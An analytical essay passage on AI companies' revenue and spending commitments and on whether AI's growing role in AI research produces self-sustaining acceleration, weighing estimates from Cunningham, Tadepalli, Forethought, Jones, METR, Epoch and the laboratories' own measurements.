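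The case against lasting demand starts with signs of saturation. By the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation, Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Summer holidays may explain part of the fall, and 4% a month is still 60% a year. But customers could also cut their spending quickly, because 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much they used its products, and little came from regular subscriptions. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Many customers also have no long-term contract.

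Cheap open models are a different threat, because they could increase the use of AI while reducing the money available to improve it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some investors doubt whether Anthropic can withstand competition from them. If last year's abilities are good enough for most office work, and competitors sell them for a fraction of the original price, only customers with harder problems will pay for the newest model. AI will then keep improving only if there are enough of those customers to fund it.

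AI companies have also committed to spending well ahead of revenue. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If Anthropic spread its $895 billion in commitments evenly over ten years and spent 55% of revenue on computing, as it did in the first half of 2026, it would need about $160 billion in annual revenue, 2.4 times its current rate. OpenAI's $750 billion in commitments falls due by the end of the decade. If OpenAI spread that over four years and spent the same share of revenue, it would need about $340 billion a year, nearly seven times its current rate.

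Even revenue growth of 60% a year may not be enough to keep AI improving at its recent pace. Training costs for leading models have risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would be 43 times as high after three years, while revenue would be only four times as high. Investors could cover the difference for a while. OpenAI's funds would last about three years at the rate it expects to spend them in 2026 and 2027, and Anthropic raised another $107 billion from share sales in November. After that, developers would need either much faster revenue growth or a way to improve AI without costs rising so quickly.

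## Whether AI's improvements speed its own development

If AI did more of the research on AI, better AI would help to produce better AI, and progress might speed up even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. AI already helps to build its successors, but that alone isn't enough. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because progress would still slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good took a different view in 1965, writing that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

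### Reading a graph of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues draw the loop as quantities joined by arrows. In their baseline graph, research labor produces new algorithmic improvements, which add to algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and training computing power together determine AI capability. Capability in turn affects new improvements, because AI now does some of the research. Efficiency also affects them directly, because past progress makes further progress easier or harder.

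Each arrow carries an elasticity. To find the strength of a route, you multiply the elasticities along it, and then you add the routes together. As with chips, growth accelerates if the total is above one:

direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → improvements) > 1.

The direct effect, 1 − β in the research equation, was 0.8 for chips. Suppose it is 0.5 for AI and that 1% more efficiency makes AI 1% more capable. If 1% more capability then raises the flow of improvements by 0.4%, the two effects add up to 0.9 and growth fades. If it raises the flow by 0.6%, they add up to 1.1 and growth accelerates. Labor and the computing power used for training don't appear in the condition because it holds both fixed.

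### Why the present loop looks too weak

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. A tenfold increase in training computing power adds about 15 index points, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. Assuming that efficiency has the same effect, a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5) for each gain in efficiency to lead to another at least as large.

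Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of ln 4 / 16, or 9%, per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain over those 16 points. The comparison is loose because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high.

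They also think the loop is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about how to proceed with research, Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and reached four times its starting level by the sixteenth, the gain over the last six would be 16% per point, just above the threshold.

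The threshold is uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress run as high as tenfold a year. If research inputs only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, which the reported gains already exceed. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold unless progress also sped up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore a reasonable reading of poor data, but changing one estimate could reverse it.

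### Cheaper AI and AI that can do more

A single measure of research effort implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress.

*Efficiency* is the amount of research work that AI does per unit of computing power, on tasks it can already do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Unlike in ordinary usage, doing an old task better counts here as a gain in efficiency.

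Gains in AI's efficiency and capability can't substitute for each other, and in the long run the smaller of the two returns determines whether research accelerates. If only efficiency improves rapidly, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves rapidly, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power and the supply of automated researchers doesn't grow.

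Tadepalli measures both as returns to cumulative research effort, with a threshold of one. For efficiency, the calculation is short. At logarithmic rates, efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli measures capability with the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remained for humans. Tadepalli credits 46% of the growth in horizons to better software, adjusts for how easily AI's tasks can substitute for human ones, and gets a capability return of 3.45.

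The smaller return is 1.07, barely enough for research to accelerate. The efficiency return could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the smaller return in 80% of cases.

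His result also depends on counting only staff as research input. If inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume after including computing power for experiments, the efficiency return would fall to 0.84. Research would then slow down, no matter how quickly AI learned to do new tasks.

### What returns above and below one would mean

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI can do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. In its simple example, AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of researchers the chips can run. If successive doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles. If they instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the second doubling takes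 1.5 months and the third takes even less.

In general, if software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to three estimates that Tadepalli lists, with a first doubling of 30 days:

| Return, r | Where the estimate comes from | First five doublings, in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 30, 35, 40, 46, 53 |
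| 1.07 | Tadepalli's efficiency return | 30, 29, 27, 26, 25 |
| 1.89 | Language models | 30, 22, 16, 11, 8 |

With returns of 1.89, the formula reaches infinity in less than four months. With returns of 1.07, it takes almost two years, which leaves much more time for some limit to take effect. Even a return below one allows rapid progress for a while. The chess figure, which is below one, gives a 32-fold improvement in about seven months.

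Forethought estimates the return at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms in general, it estimates a return of about 4, because the typical algorithm improved 28% a year while the number of programmers grew about 7%. After allowing for gains these estimates leave out, such as better ways of using a finished model, Forethought puts the return for AI software at roughly 1 to 4.

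### The need for experiments

Those estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast and researchers used much of it to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments. With a fixed number of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether research would accelerate.

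Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It also argues that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Both replies work best if ideas that help small models also help large ones, but there is evidence that many don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite work which found that efficiency in the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms are useless without more computing power for training, so capability stops rising once the number of chips stops growing. The truth is presumably less extreme, but past progress may be a poor guide to a period with fixed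 hardware.

Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model altogether, so his 49% takes no account of this objection.

Training time is a lesser obstacle. A large model can take months to train, which would delay each round of improvement, but developers could use part of an efficiency gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain cuts training time to a third and leaves a tenfold gain for a more powerful model.

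### How far bottlenecks hold research back

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much very good machines can speed up research if people still do part of it. (He is not the Charles Jones behind the research equation.) In his main example, research tasks combine like the stages of a journey, so speeding up one stage can save at most the time that stage used to take.

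Machines account for about a third of research spending. Suppose they become infinitely good at their present tasks:

1. Removing a third of the delay makes research 1.5 times as fast.
2. The laboratory can then spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which makes them 1.5 times as fast again.

The total gain is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need microscopes or buildings, the gain falls to 1.44.

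The share of human tasks that AI can take over matters much more. Research would become four times as fast if infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. Jones expects much larger gains in software design, which is nearly all thinking, than in drug development, which needs many physical experiments.

The strength of these bottlenecks is uncertain. Jones relies partly on a study of how people of different abilities combine in research teams, and machines may combine differently. He also points out that a computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has advanced far less.

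Jones's limits apply to a given division of work between people and AI, so they can change as AI takes over more tasks. With bottlenecks as strong as in Jones's main example, Tadepalli's capability return would fall from 3.45 to about 2.7, which is still well above one. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't rule out acceleration, but they make temporary spurts likely. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that can improve only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses half the computing power, cutting one's use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other.

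### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that AI is already accelerating the company's work but no AI can yet develop its own successor without people. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Engineers may be writing as much code themselves as before, or more, even though they now write only a fifth of the total. Each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and a fifth of that is 1.6 times the old total. Lines are a poor measure of value, though, since AI can make code longer without making it more useful.

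A more informative measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic sorted its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision on the tasks it led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and didn't publish the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

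Even so, the total allows a rough test of Tadepalli's capability estimate. His figures imply that the share of work only humans can do should have fallen from 99% to about 28% in those six months. By Anthropic's measure, the share that Claude did not lead fell only to 74%. If that slower rate were correct, the capability return would be about 0.8, and capability would hold research back as well. The two shares are not equivalent, because a company may take months to hand over work that AI can already do, but the gap is large enough to make his estimate of 3.45 look doubtful.

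OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. The company made the measurements itself, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

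### Whether the pace has doubled

More automation should eventually speed up progress. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its overall pace, despite a reported fourfold gain in staff productivity, because it estimated that doubling the pace would require productivity gains roughly ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. It argues that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's figures imply they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If the pace rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. The evidence could also be reconciled if the staff overestimated how much AI helped them, as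 Redwood's title suggests. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

A later assessment by METR found a larger effect. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026, according to the website Globaia. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup in October, mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without researchers.

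This is the best evidence so far that the loop has a measurable effect, but Globaia's account is second-hand, the range is wide, and the evidence covers one company and one type of task. The pace can also double once and then stay constant, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace to keep rising without more staff or chips.

### Exponential or accelerating

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers the whole industry, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In Epoch's later data, up to September 2026, the best score rose 14 points a year from September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. These figures fit a single increase in the growth rate in 2024, followed by a roughly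 steady pace. If the pace had doubled again in August 2025, the best score would have been above 180 by September 2026.

A steady rise in the index is linear in points but exponential in equivalent computing power. A tenfold increase in training computing power adds about 15 points, so a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to multiplying computing power by ten every year. The steady pace also required rapidly growing inputs. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. AI's help may be offsetting the growing difficulty of research, in which case AI would be speeding its own development even though the index's rise is not accelerating.

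Individual models can depart from the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the index's jump with Mythos Preview may be temporary, because the model seems to belong to a new and larger class. A bigger model can raise the score once without making the next improvement come sooner. The technology writer Ramez Naam put Mythos Preview on Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump, although at least one other score in his graph was wrong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That counts against a strong feedback loop at OpenAI, but AI could still have been speeding up other parts of the work.

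METR's time horizons give more support for acceleration. In its January 2026 figures, the horizon's doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Growth clearly sped up, but because these periods overlap, the figures could reflect either a single jump in the growth rate or a continuing rise. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%. Later estimates from other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

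METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the most capable models have reached that limit. In May 2026 it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubled every four months from then on, it would have been about 40 hours by September; if it doubled every two months, about 136 hours. Both would appear as "above 16 hours", so METR's tests can't distinguish steady growth from acceleration in the months when Anthropic reported that Claude had begun to lead a large share of its research.

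Longer tests would help, but future progress will also depend on companies' choices. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
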